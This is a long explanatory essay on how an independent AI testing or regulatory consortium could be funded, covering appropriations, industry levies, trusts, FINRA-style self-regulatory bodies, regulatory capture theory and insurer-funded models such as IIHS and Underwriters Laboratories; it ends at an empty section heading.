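# How to fund an independent AI regulatory consortium

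## The proposal for a self-funded AI consortium

An AI regulatory consortium is a proposed body that would test AI models and monitor their effects, with AI developers (usually called labs), insurers, government, researchers and the public all taking some part. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, argued for one in September 2023. If the labs funded it at their own discretion, they could cut its funding when they disliked its findings, and so could the party in power if a legislature funded it year by year. Frazier therefore proposed self-funding, meaning income that reaches a body without a yearly vote of the legislature, but he gave the subject only one paragraph. By 2026 Google, the head of its AI lab and officials in the Trump administration were all working on related bodies, and most of them had said little more about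 funding than he did.

### What Frazier proposed

Frazier (2023), in *The Case for Prioritizing the Creation of an AI Benchmarking Consortium*, started from the problem that labs hold nearly all the facts outsiders need to judge a model's risk. His example was ChatGPT, which OpenAI released without usable detail on its architecture, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method. Using a list from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, he set out what a monitor would have to track: what goes into a system, who built it and how large it is, which tests and safety checks the developer ran, what resulted (users, revenue, documented accidents), and side effects such as lost privacy or fading skills. Outsiders did not know which of these facts the labs collected. Lawmakers had by then introduced AI regulation in 25 states, and Frazier worried that legislators would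 write rules without this information, and that such rules could protect the incumbents or drive labs abroad.

His model for closing the gap came from car safety. In the 1950s, American academics published crash-injury research specific enough that automakers quickly fitted safety door latches, although nobody could require them to. A group of insurers saw that the method worked and in 1959 founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) to apply it on a larger scale. The institute crashes cars, publishes ratings that ordinary buyers can understand, and revises the tests when automakers learn to pass them or add new features. Some safety features that automakers adopted under this pressure later became the basis of federal rules.

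The institute also publicly contradicts the auto industry. When automakers advertised their 1972 models as safer than earlier ones, it ran both through the same tests and found that the new cars cost more to repair. Frazier attributed the public's trust in the institute to findings like this and to its financial independence from automakers, since insurers fund it. He granted that the comparison is limited because a car crash is immediate and visible to everyone, while some AI harms may build up over years and escape even experts.

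The consortium would design benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do), run them, publish the results and monitor how AI affects society. It would not license models or write binding rules. Frazier thought this made it easier to launch than a full regulator, because it would need fewer resources and provoke fewer arguments about values. Senators such as Ted Cruz, who opposed regulation because it would let China pull ahead, would have less to object to. Even with this narrow mandate, the consortium would not be cheap. Until it had built up some prestige, it would have to start by "fighting money with money", in Frazier's words, because the people best able to find a model's hidden dangers are those whom labs pay most.

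Frazier suggested three possible sources of funding. AI insurers might support the consortium as car insurers support IIHS, "should such an insurance market form". The largest labs might create and maintain a trust for it, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions on Facebook and Instagram. Or the consortium might copy the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US agency funded through the Federal Reserve, the central bank, rather than through Congress's annual budget process. Frazier added that funding like the CFPB's would make the consortium less likely to bend to partisan interests and would protect it from shortfalls. He gave no sums, did not rank the three sources, and did not discuss what would happen if a funder stopped paying.

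### Appropriations, levies, trusts and self-regulatory organizations

A few terms recur in every later proposal, and the useful thing to ask about each is who can stop the money.

An appropriation is money that a legislature grants to a public body, usually for one year. Congress funds the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) this way. NIST is the Commerce Department's measurement agency, and it houses the government's AI testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Congress can grant less the following year, or attach conditions.

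A levy, called an assessment or a fee in some laws, is a compulsory charge that firms pay to fund the body overseeing them. US securities brokers must pay one to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) to stay in business, even if they dislike FINRA. Its budget of $1.3 billion is almost as large as that of the federal securities regulator, according to Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*.

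A trust is money that a giver places under trustees, who must spend it on a stated purpose. Frazier had Meta's trust for the Oversight Board in mind. If a trust is irrevocable, the giver cannot take the money back but can still decline to add more, which matters a lot if the trustees spend the capital instead of only its returns.

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private industry body that writes and enforces binding rules under the supervision of a government agency. FINRA, for example, is an SRO that every brokerage must join. It writes rules for its members and punishes those who break them, while its supervisor, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules, can change them, and hears appeals. An SRO is a type of institution, not a source of money, but compulsory membership allows it to collect a levy.

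Frazier wrote that the consortium could be "a government entity, a private entity, or a hybrid", provided that it had the right capacities, but its form largely determines how it can be funded. A private nonprofit could accept money from insurers or a trust immediately, without a new law. It could not compel anybody to pay, and it would have no claim on the Federal Reserve unless Congress created one. Congress can let a federal agency draw money from the Federal Reserve or charge a compulsory fee, but an agency generally may not keep private gifts without permission from Congress, so a trust endowed by labs suits it badly. A hybrid such as an SRO can stay outside the government and still charge a compulsory fee, but it needs a statute to do so.

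### The proposals of 2026

Frazier did not list a levy, probably because his consortium would have had no power over the labs, and a mandatory fee fits more naturally with a body that firms must obey. Most 2026 proposals called for binding rules, and most called for industry to pay, but several did not specify whether the money would come from a levy, membership dues or donations.

Mark Thomas, then a student at Harvard Law School, published the first of these proposals on 29 April. He wanted Congress to create a supervising agency and to turn the Frontier Model Forum, whose members included every major US lab except Elon Musk's xAI, into a self-regulatory organization with compulsory membership. Fees from the labs would fund it instead of annual appropriations, so that it could pay market wages. He did not say in April what the fee would be a percentage of, how high it would be, or how the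 members, perhaps a dozen, would divide it.

In June Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI governance, but only Google's took up the FINRA structure. *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) suggests a "frontier AI regulatory organization", or FARO, which would set safety standards for the most capable models and pay market-rate salaries. Google argues that the industry could fund a FARO because it already funds other private regulators under federal oversight. The analogy doesn't settle whether companies would have to pay, because Google's precedents include both FINRA, which brokers must pay, and the American Medical Association, which doctors are free not to join. Walker (2026), Google's president of global affairs, used the looser phrase "industry-backed" when he announced the plan on 25 June in *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach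 to AI governance*. Frazier later interviewed Walker on a Lawfare podcast and introduced the FARO as "privately funded". Google's chapter on frontier models gives no fee base or rate, and it leaves open whether the Commerce, Treasury or Energy department would supervise the FARO.

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, followed on 14 July with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA. He devoted one sentence to its funding, which would have to be "substantial and likely mostly come from industry" to attract first-rate staff and pay for the computing power needed for large-scale testing. The word "mostly" implies that others would contribute, but he did not say who, nor did he name an amount. Federal agencies and the US National Labs would help with national security tests, so public budgets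 might well cover some of the cost.

Labs would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, but Hassabis did not say in the essay whether payment would also be voluntary in that phase. He also wanted the standards body to set the benchmarks that make a company a "Frontier Lab". If the fee depended on that label, the body would decide who has to pay it.

Hassabis said in Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted the body at work "before year-end". Jeremy Kahn, Fortune's AI editor, judged in *A FINRA for AI?* (2026) that the plan would probably appeal to the White House partly because labs would pay instead of taxpayers. Dario Amodei of Anthropic preferred a federal agency that could block model releases from the agency's first day, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Such an agency would be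 funded by appropriations unless Congress gave it another source of income.

Three days after the essay, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a similar plan inside the administration (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). The new regulator would report to the SEC, and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing the proposal. The Bloomberg story, which appears in Claims Journal as *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), relied on anonymous sources and described the plan as subject to change. Its reporters could not determine how the government would fund the body.

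The most definite answer, again from Thomas, came on 30 July. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) dropped the fee on labs and proposed a charge on companies that sell computing power, with a floor and a ceiling in the statute and a budget that the supervisor must approve. Thomas left the percentages for the floor and ceiling blank, but he put the cost of employing a high-quality AI engineer at about $1 million a year, one of the few figures in this debate that a budget could start from.

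His case for a private body also depends heavily on that figure. Congress could in theory let an ordinary agency take industry money and set its own pay, he conceded, but it does not write statutes that let civil servants earn $1 million. He also claimed that Congress has never given a direct regulator all the advantages of an SRO. That may be true of the advantages as a whole, but it is not true of income alone, since Congress funds the CFPB, a direct regulator, outside the annual appropriations.

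Administration officials circulated a draft executive order for an AI self-regulatory organization, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in August that it had stopped moving. A Wall Street Journal account, which Hindustan Times carried in September as *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, partly explains why. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Musk each told President Trump that they disliked the idea of an industry-funded regulator, and Trump did not agree to set one up. Musk had called Hassabis's framework "thoughtful" in July. The objections in the account concern who would sit on the body and whether it would concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and none seems to be about cost.

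Those three labs continued without the government. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working with the other two on a standards body (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By the end of the month, the project was reportedly named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and modelled on FINRA (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). Its funding would differ from FINRA's because, without a statute, such a body can collect dues only from firms that choose to join. A member that objects to a finding can leave and stop paying.

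The government adopted an even lighter arrangement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed on 29 September. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promises internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor to check them again, and an independent committee of its own board to act on the audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, and the firm's summary of the terms includes no common fund or fee. The closest the accord comes to a funding model is that each company hires its own auditor.

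On 3 December officials met the signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) to set dates. The companies agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House statement, as reported by CNA, does not cover who would set an auditor's fee or whether a company could replace an auditor whose report it disliked. The Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force that Trump created on 4 October, has 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to recommend how to oversee the technology. Its head, Jay Clayton, has named incident reporting as a central priority and is considering making it mandatory, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

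## Partisan capture, industry capture and funding shortfalls

Frazier wanted self-funding to protect a consortium from partisan pressure and funding shortfalls. A third danger is that the labs might come to control the body that tests them. These dangers need separate names because a funding source that protects against one can make another worse.

### Capture and democratic control

Partisan capture means that a body's decisions follow the interests of the party in power instead of the body's mandate. Industry capture means that they follow the interests of the firms the body oversees. A funding shortfall is income too low or too irregular for the body to do its assigned work.

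Partisan and industry capture are both departures from a mandate, and elected politicians are entitled to change mandates. If a party campaigns on halving the budget of an AI testing body, wins, and halves it, the body has a funding shortfall but is not captured as long as it keeps publishing whatever it finds. It is partisan capture if a committee chair from the new majority privately tells the director that next year's money depends on a gentler report about a favored company, and the director gives in, even if the budget stays the same. A law that openly forbids the body to run a certain kind of test is still democratic control, even if it is unwise, because it changes the mandate in public and voters can punish whoever passed it.

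Real cases are harder to sort because the same cut can keep an election promise and benefit the industry. After business leaders complained about the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which polices dangerous household goods in the United States, the Reagan administration sharply cut its staff, and in 1981 Congress amended its statute to limit its power to set mandatory standards. By 2007 it had about 400 full-time employees, less than half as many as in 1980, according to Claims Journal (2007). Reagan had campaigned for less regulation and the amendment went through Congress, so a good deal of this was democratic control. But the complaints came from firms that the commission oversaw. In *Agency Hygiene*, Bagley (2010) treats pressure on legislators to slash an agency's funding as a form of capture, even when the agency's own staff act in good faith.

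The commission's budget request for fiscal 2026 went further. Consumer Reports' *CPSC Budget Request Would Eliminate Agency, Jeopardize Public Safety* reported that it proposed abolishing the commission and moving its work to the health department. By the definitions used here, that is also democratic control as long as Congress decides.

### Why regulators drift toward industry

The economic theory of capture goes back to George Stigler's 1971 paper *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". The state can subsidize an industry, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. An industry that wants such help offers a political party votes and resources in return, including campaign contributions. The public usually loses more in total than the industry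 gains, but each voter loses so little that learning about the loss isn't worth the trouble.

Stigler's best evidence concerned trucks. In the early 1930s every American state limited their size and weight, and railroads, which were losing short-haul freight to them, had an interest in strict limits. Stigler found that states allowed heavier trucks where the average rail haul was longer, because trucks threatened railroads less there, and also where farms had more trucks and the roads were better. For four-wheel trucks, these factors accounted for about half of the variation in weight limits among the 48 states. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck serving one railroad station could carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck serving two or more, which therefore competed with the railroad, could carry only 7,000.

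Stigler also tested his theory against the dates when states began to license occupations such as barbers and dentists, and he admitted that those results were not robust. Later readers have kept the mechanism but dropped the claim that it holds "as a rule". An essay in ProMarket lists overclaiming as the article's first weakness. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), Sam Peltzman, another Chicago economist, defends a milder version, in which rules that improve health or safety can still favor incumbents. For example, large drug companies can bear the cost of proving a drug safe more easily than small ones.

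If the labs captured an AI consortium, they might want tests that everybody passes, or tests so expensive that new competitors can't afford them. Stigler conjectured that the more concentrated an industry is, the more it can invest in getting the rules it wants, and frontier AI is very concentrated. Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk's objection to an industry-funded regulator raised a similar worry, that it would strengthen OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

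Stigler wrote about votes and campaign money, while Laffont and Tirole's *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991) focuses on information that an agency has and Congress lacks. In their model, Congress cannot see how efficient a firm is. The agency sometimes finds out, and can either report it or keep quiet. If silence is worth an amount *G* to the firm, the firm can offer the agency a share of it. This side payment need not be a bribe; a hint of a future job can be enough. Such favors are awkward to deliver, so a dollar spent by the firm is worth only some fraction *k* of a dollar to the agency. To rely on honest reports, Congress must therefore reward disclosure by at least *k* × *G* or make *G* smaller.

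Two of their results bear on AI testing. Regulation does not simply go to the group willing to pay most for it, and a group has more power when it gains from keeping Congress ignorant. A lab with a dangerous finding to hide is in that position. Just before a product launch, an evaluator's silence could be worth far more to the lab than the evaluator's salary. A secure income for the consortium does little to reduce the temptation to sell that silence, because the money arrives whether or not the evaluators report what they found. A rule that every result must be published on a fixed date helps more, because it gives evaluators less opportunity to take money for withholding results.

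Barkow (2010) reached a similar conclusion in *Insulating Agencies*, arguing that the usual marks of independence, such as a multimember board whose members the president cannot freely dismiss, are often not the most effective protection against interest groups. According to a review in Jotwell, the CPSC had these protections and still became notoriously ineffective. The review lists less familiar protections that Barkow examined, including expertise requirements for leaders, limits on taking industry jobs after leaving the agency, authority shared with other agencies, and the power to give information directly to the public. Frazier's consortium would rely mainly on that last power.

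To establish that an agency was captured, Bagley argues, an investigator needs to know what the interest group did to influence it, what the agency then did, and whether it would have acted more zealously without the pressure. He applied this test to the federal pipeline safety agency after an explosion in California killed seven people in September 2010. The industry may have captured the agency, or the agency may have lacked legal authority, competent staff or sufficient resources, and the lack of resources could itself have come from lobbying in Congress. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss set a comparable standard in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013). An accuser has to say what the public interest required, show that policy moved away from it toward the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended the shift and plausibly caused it. An accusation of partisan capture should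 meet the same standard, with the governing party in place of the industry.

### CAISI, the UK institute and the 2026 midterms

CAISI has been funded by appropriations since it began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and gave it a new mandate. A March presentation (NIST 2026) lists five focus areas: spreading AI through the US economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, tracking competition with China, secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. CAISI still tests for cyber, chemical and biological threats, but three of the five areas concern adoption or competition with China.

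This doesn't quite fit the definition of partisan capture. CAISI has no formal authorization from Congress, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. The executive branch wrote CAISI's mandate and could therefore rewrite it. No one can show that a body strayed from its mandate unless that mandate is one the party in power cannot change alone.

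CAISI's budget is small, less than a hundredth of FINRA's. For fiscal 2026 Congress directed "no less than" $55 million to NIST's AI work but only "up to" $10 million for new work through CAISI, according to Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Gates and Szakal (2026), in *NIST Budget Update*, put CAISI's funding at $11.0 million in June and reported that the administration wanted $28.0 million for fiscal 2027. Thomas estimated that a top engineer costs $1 million a year, so $11 million would employ eleven and leave nothing for computing power.

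The June draft bill from Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, would write CAISI into law and authorize $100 million a year for fiscal years 2027 through 2029. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, but the bill would give CAISI a congressional mandate, which by the argument above matters as much as the money.

The UK institute changed in a similar way. A Conservative government created it in 2023, after committing £100 million to the task force that preceded it. Labour won the 2024 election, kept the institute, and in February 2025 renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, not on bias or freedom of speech. In both countries, ministers redirected the institute without needing to cut its funding first.

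Democrats took control of the US Congress in the November 2026 elections, winning at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. The new majority takes over in January 2027, and its plans for CAISI's budget are unclear. Politico reported that Trahan was reworking another AI bill, the FRONTIER Act, and might advance it without Obernolte, so the cooperation behind the June draft may not last. Trump keeps his veto, and Democrats will still need Republican support to pass the 12 annual appropriations bills (NPR, *Democrats win full control of Congress*, 2026).

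### The argument for self-funding, premise by premise

Frazier did not spell out why self-funding should protect a consortium from partisan pressure, but the argument seems to need four premises:

1. Whoever can cut a body's money can steer the body.
2. Yearly appropriations give that power to the majority in the legislature.
3. Self-funding takes the power away.
4. No other lever does the same work, so a majority that loses control of the money loses control of the body.

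There is good evidence that funders influence the agencies that depend on them. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026) explains that agencies follow the expectations of the legislators who fund them because they fear cuts or restrictive riders (conditions attached to a spending bill) in the next round. *Self-Funding and Agency Independence* (Kruly, 2013) adds that a threat alone may be enough. Arthur Levitt, a former SEC chairman, complained that Congress had often "held the SEC captive" by threatening its funding when constituents disliked an important rule. For a testing body, such threats are more worrying than cuts, because a cut by itself only means fewer tests. Any funder could have this influence, so an argument for keeping Congress from controlling the money also applies to the labs.

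Yearly appropriations only partly give this power to "the majority". The Trump administration requested $831.9 million for NIST for fiscal 2026, according to NIST's *FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025). Congress, which the president's party then controlled, enacted about $1.18 billion, excluding projects that individual members added. From January, no party will be able to write the budget alone.

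Blocking a budget is much easier than writing one, and an appropriation runs out unless Congress renews it. In the Supreme Court's *CFPB v. CFSAA* (2024), Justice Thomas wrote that the annual process forces agencies to "regularly implore Congress" for the next year's funds. The fiscal 2026 funding agreement appeared in January, three months into the fiscal year. A small group that cannot win a vote against a testing body may still be able to delay its funding, so annual appropriations expose the body to shortfalls even when nobody is trying to capture it.

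Whether self-funding removes Congress's power over an agency's budget depends on how the term is defined. Kruly contrasts two agencies that charge the firms or banks they oversee. The Federal Communications Commission collects fees, but only in the total amounts that appropriations acts require. The Federal Reserve Board sets its own charge on the regional reserve banks and spends the proceeds without congressional approval. Kruly calls only the Federal Reserve Board self-funded. By that standard, a levy on AI labs would not be self-funding if Congress had to release the money each year. Congress can still repeal a self-funding law, but the law stays in force until then, so opponents would have to assemble a majority and get past a veto. With an annual appropriation, they could simply wait for the funding to lapse.

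The weakest of the four claims is that no other lever has the same effect as control over funding. A government can also appoint a friendly director, dismiss a hostile one where the law allows, or amend the statute. CAISI is the clearest counterexample, because the Commerce Secretary changed its mandate and the same administration then asked Congress to more than double its budget. Self-funding would not have prevented the change in mandate. It could even make things worse, since Kruly finds that removing Congress's control of the money initially shifts power to the president, unless the law also limits the president's control over the agency. Stigler similarly wrote in 1971 that reformers who wanted a different commission would have to change its political support and reward commissioners for something other than serving the industry.

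Control over funding is usually Congress's easiest way to influence an agency, so a body with its own income forces its opponents to use slower and more visible methods. Kruly recounts how congressional Republicans who failed to change the Dodd-Frank financial reforms by ordinary legislation turned to withholding money from the agencies that carried them out. Protection from this tactic seems worth having, but it is much narrower than Frazier's readers might expect, and it does not address who runs the body.

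### The accountability objection

The main argument against self-funding is that it also removes pressure that voters are entitled to apply. In *PHH Corp. v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, one judge complained that the law had freed the CFPB from Congress's most effective check short of restructuring the agency. Kruly describes self-funding as perhaps "the ultimate weapon of legislative entrenchment". The CFPB's architects gave up their own control of its budget partly to make it harder for a later Congress under the other party to weaken the agency, and that party would be unlikely to see the arrangement as nonpartisan.

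Defenders of self-funding reply that Congress can end the arrangement at any time. *Dual Insulation?* (2022), a law professor's post on the Credit Slips blog, argued that Congress loses no constitutional control without annual appropriations, and that the differences are only practical. An essay on the Notice & Comment blog calls annual appropriations "generally a good idea" but points out that the Constitution sets a time limit, two years, only on money to raise and support armies. Social Security benefits, for example, have a permanent appropriation.

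This reply is weaker than it seems, because the practical difference is the reason for wanting self-funding, so its defenders can't also treat that difference as trivial. A better answer is that the drawbacks of independence depend on the body's powers. Carrigan and Poole (2015) describe independence as a trade-off: it brings stability, more durable policy and deeper expertise, but it somewhat reduces public accountability and adds some risk of industry capture. These drawbacks are much more serious for a self-regulatory organization that can fine a lab or keep it out of the market than for a consortium that only tests models and publishes results, since a company that disagrees with the consortium can publish its own evidence and go on selling. Congress could also fix the income for several years at a time, so that each new majority would eventually have its say but could not use next year's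 budget as a threat.

### Five questions to ask of any funding source

Insurers, trusts, the Federal Reserve and levies differ in who controls the money, but the same five questions apply to all of them.

1. Who sets the amount? A payer can starve a body without ever refusing to pay, as the "up to" in CAISI's funding illustrates. It matters whether the figure comes from a statute, a formula, the body itself or the payer's goodwill.
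2. Who can stop the payment? This includes people who can stop it by doing nothing. An appropriation ends unless Congress renews it, and a voluntary contribution ends when the donor loses interest.
3. Who gains if the body goes soft? In Laffont and Tirole's terms, this asks how much silence is worth to the people paying. Car insurers lose money when cars are dangerous, so they have little reason to want flattering crash tests. A lab about to release a model may have a great deal to gain from a flattering evaluation.
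4. Does income grow with the work? A consortium's costs would rise with the number of models, the computing power needed to test them and the salaries that labs offer its staff. A fixed sum that looks generous at the start could become a shortfall within a few years.
5. What happens in a bad year? The stock market may fall, Congress may miss its deadline, or a large contributor may go bankrupt or walk out after a damaging report. The body needs reserves or a second source of income, because a year in which labs are cutting costs could be a dangerous one in which to stop testing their models.

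## Funding by insurers

Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), Frazier's model for a consortium, because dangerous cars cost them money. AI insurers would have the same reason to fund a consortium only if they covered the harms it studies, and in 2026 many insurers were trying to avoid covering them.

### Why insurers pay for safety research

An insurer charges a premium at the start of the year and then pays any claims that follow, so every accident avoided before the policy ends adds to its profit. Competition eventually forces it to pass much of the saving on to customers. Trout (2026) argues in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that the insurer still gains, because cheaper cover attracts more buyers and steadier losses let it hold less capital in reserve. Trout works at the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC),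 which sells AI insurance, although he did the research before he joined.

Research is harder for an insurer to justify than inspecting a client's factory, because competitors benefit from it too. Suppose a study costs $1 million and leads to a redesign that cuts claims across the market by $5 million. An insurer with a tenth of the market would save $500,000, so it would lose money if it paid for the study alone. If insurers with 94 percent of the market split the cost in proportion to their market share, they would save $4.7 million between them, and each would save more than it paid.

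### How the highway safety institute raises its money

Three insurance associations, which represented 80 percent of the US auto insurance market, founded IIHS in 1959, at first only to support other people's safety work. According to IIHS's *Who we are*, it became a research body about a decade later under William Haddon, who had been the first federal highway safety chief. IIHS opened its own crash-test center in 1992 and began publishing crash ratings in 1995.

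More than 100 insurers now belong, and they write 94 percent of US private auto liability premiums, according to IIHS's *Membership*. Each one's yearly payment follows a formula:

payment = institute's budget × (member's liability premiums ÷ all members' liability premiums)

A member with a tenth of the premiums pays a tenth of the budget. New members pay 20 percent of their share in the first year and reach the full amount in the fifth. The board sets a minimum. Because the formula divides a budget instead of taking a percentage of premiums, the institute's income does not automatically fall when premiums do. But if a member leaves, the others must pay more or the board must spend less.

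Members are free to leave, and an insurer that never joined would still benefit from safer cars. To attract and keep members, the institute's affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute, gives them exclusive access to combined claims data from insurers and to software that identifies a car's model and equipment from its serial number. Even so, the institute's income isn't guaranteed, and in its strategic plan for 2025–29, IIHS calls keeping its current members "our primary focus".

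The institute's directors are unpaid and its board chair changes every year or two, according to the tax filings in ProPublica's *Insurance Institute For Highway Safety*. The president, David Harkey, previously ran a university highway research center. Harkey (2025) told a House subcommittee that US and Canadian auto insurers wholly fund the institute's work.

In 2023 the institute took in $36.3 million, including $2.2 million from selling assets, and spent $34.1 million. Its data affiliate had $5.2 million in revenue in 2024, according to ProPublica's *Highway Loss Data Institute*. These budgets are small by the standards of AI. At Thomas's estimate of $1 million a year for a top engineer, the institute's 2023 spending would cover 34 of them.

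### What the ratings changed

About half of the vehicles in the first ratings were rated marginal or poor. Since the 2013 model year, virtually all have earned a good rating on the same test. When the institute added a front crash test with a smaller overlap in 2012, most vehicles again did badly at first and then improved. This pattern across successive tests is strong evidence that automakers redesigned cars to pass them. It doesn't establish that fewer people died, because a car can be designed to do well on a test without protecting people better in real crashes.

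Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, tried to count the deaths avoided. For each of five crash tests, they first calculated an effectiveness, *E*, by comparing deaths per registered vehicle:

*E* = 1 − (death rate in vehicles rated good ÷ death rate in vehicles rated lower)

They then asked how many more people would have died in a given year if the share of good-rated vehicles had never risen from its starting level:

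lives saved = *D* × *E* × (*G* − *G*₀) ÷ (1 − *E* × *G*)

Here *D* is the number of deaths that year, *G* is the share of rated vehicles with a good rating, and *G*₀ is that share at the start. For people wearing seat belts, the side-crash test had an *E* of 0.47. If 1,000 of them died in side crashes in some year, and the good share had risen from 20 to 90 percent, the formula would give about 570 lives saved. (Only the 0.47 comes from the study.)

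The total for 1999 to 2024 was 48,352 lives saved, about half of them because of the original front test. Schumacher and her colleagues valued these lives at $538 billion and compared that with the $600 million that member companies had contributed over the years.

The count is probably too high for the tests it covers, because the formula attributes every increase in the share of good cars to the ratings, and automakers would surely have strengthened some of those cars anyway. The researchers tried to limit this problem by including only vehicles with frontal airbags and, after the relevant federal rules appeared, only those with side airbags and electronic stability control. A 2024 federal report did not attribute a specific number of lives saved to the institute's tests, because it had already counted overlapping improvements to vehicles. The researchers work for the institute and released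 the study as a preprint.

Comparisons between cars on the road at the same time are easier to trust, although the institute made these too. IIHS's *Vehicles that earn good side-impact ratings have lower driver death risk* (2011) looked only at vehicles with side airbags and controlled for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's type and weight. It found that drivers of vehicles rated good were 70 percent less likely to die in a left-side crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* found that drivers of vehicles rated good in that test were only 12 percent less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of vehicles rated poor. The ratings seem to track real danger, though some tests do so much better than others.

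The $538 billion is an estimate of what society would pay to prevent those deaths. The insurers' return on their $600 million is only the claims they would otherwise have paid. The difference matters less for cars than it might for AI because nearly every state makes drivers carry liability insurance, so a car insurer pays even when its customer hits a stranger.

### Underwriters Laboratories and who pays for the test

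Fire insurers had set up a similar arrangement much earlier. In 1894, they backed the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau as it began testing electrical equipment, a new technology that was burning down buildings they insured. The bureau became Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose safety mark now appears on billions of products. Manufacturers have since replaced insurers as its funders, paying UL to test their goods.

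Both sides of a debate over AI testing cite this history. Some policymakers want to license independent verification organizations, private bodies that would check whether AI developers manage their risks adequately. Developers would usually hire these bodies themselves. Supporters cite UL as a certifier that is trusted even though manufacturers pay it. Weil (2026), in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, replies that UL earned its authority while it answered to insurers. He thinks manufacturers' fees do little harm today because a toaster might burn the people who buy it, so they want an honest test. A rogue AI model, by contrast, might attack a company that never bought it.

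Weil's explanation seems incomplete, since an electrical fire can also spread to neighbors who never chose the product. Pressure from insurers may explain part of UL's continued reliability. Fire insurers also founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and local governments usually adopt its model codes. Building owners comply mainly because they could not otherwise get fire insurance, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. A manufacturer has little use for a safety mark that insurers and inspectors don't trust. Insurers might therefore help an AI consortium even without funding it, by refusing to cover systems it hasn't tested.

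### Nuclear power and shared liability

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957 because insurers would not cover commercial reactors at any price the utilities could pay. The act, whose current term runs to 2065, put a federal backstop above private insurance. It also says that after a serious accident at any reactor, the owner of every licensed reactor may have to pay a share of the damages, called a retrospective assessment. Each operator therefore has a financial reason to care how carefully the others run their plants.

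Two bodies provide much of the private insurance for nuclear plants. American Nuclear Insurers is a pool of insurance companies, and Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL) is a mutual owned by its policyholders. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, plant operators set up their own safety institute, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects and grades plants. NEIL takes these grades into account when it sets premiums, so a bad inspection can raise an operator's premiums before any accident happens.

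Trout cites nuclear power to argue that insurers can price disasters that have rarely happened. In the 1970s, insurers estimated one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while the latest government report estimated one per 20,000 years. The insurers' estimate turned out to be within the right order of magnitude. Trout wants AI companies to form a nonprofit mutual like the nuclear industry's NEIL, which would charge each company according to its risk and activity and invest in safety research that no single company would fund.

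A mutual of this kind could pay for a consortium, but the labs would own the mutual. Trout answers that no single policyholder would control the board, but three labs with a shared interest in easy tests could still dominate it together. The nuclear model would work better if the law also made each lab pay part of the damages from the others' accidents, as Weil proposes, because each lab would then want tough tests at least for its competitors.

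CSIS also points out that Price-Anderson covers roughly a hundred reactors at known sites under one regulator, where an accident is a single local event, while a defect in a widely used AI model could cause losses at thousands of companies at once.

### The AI insurance market in 2026

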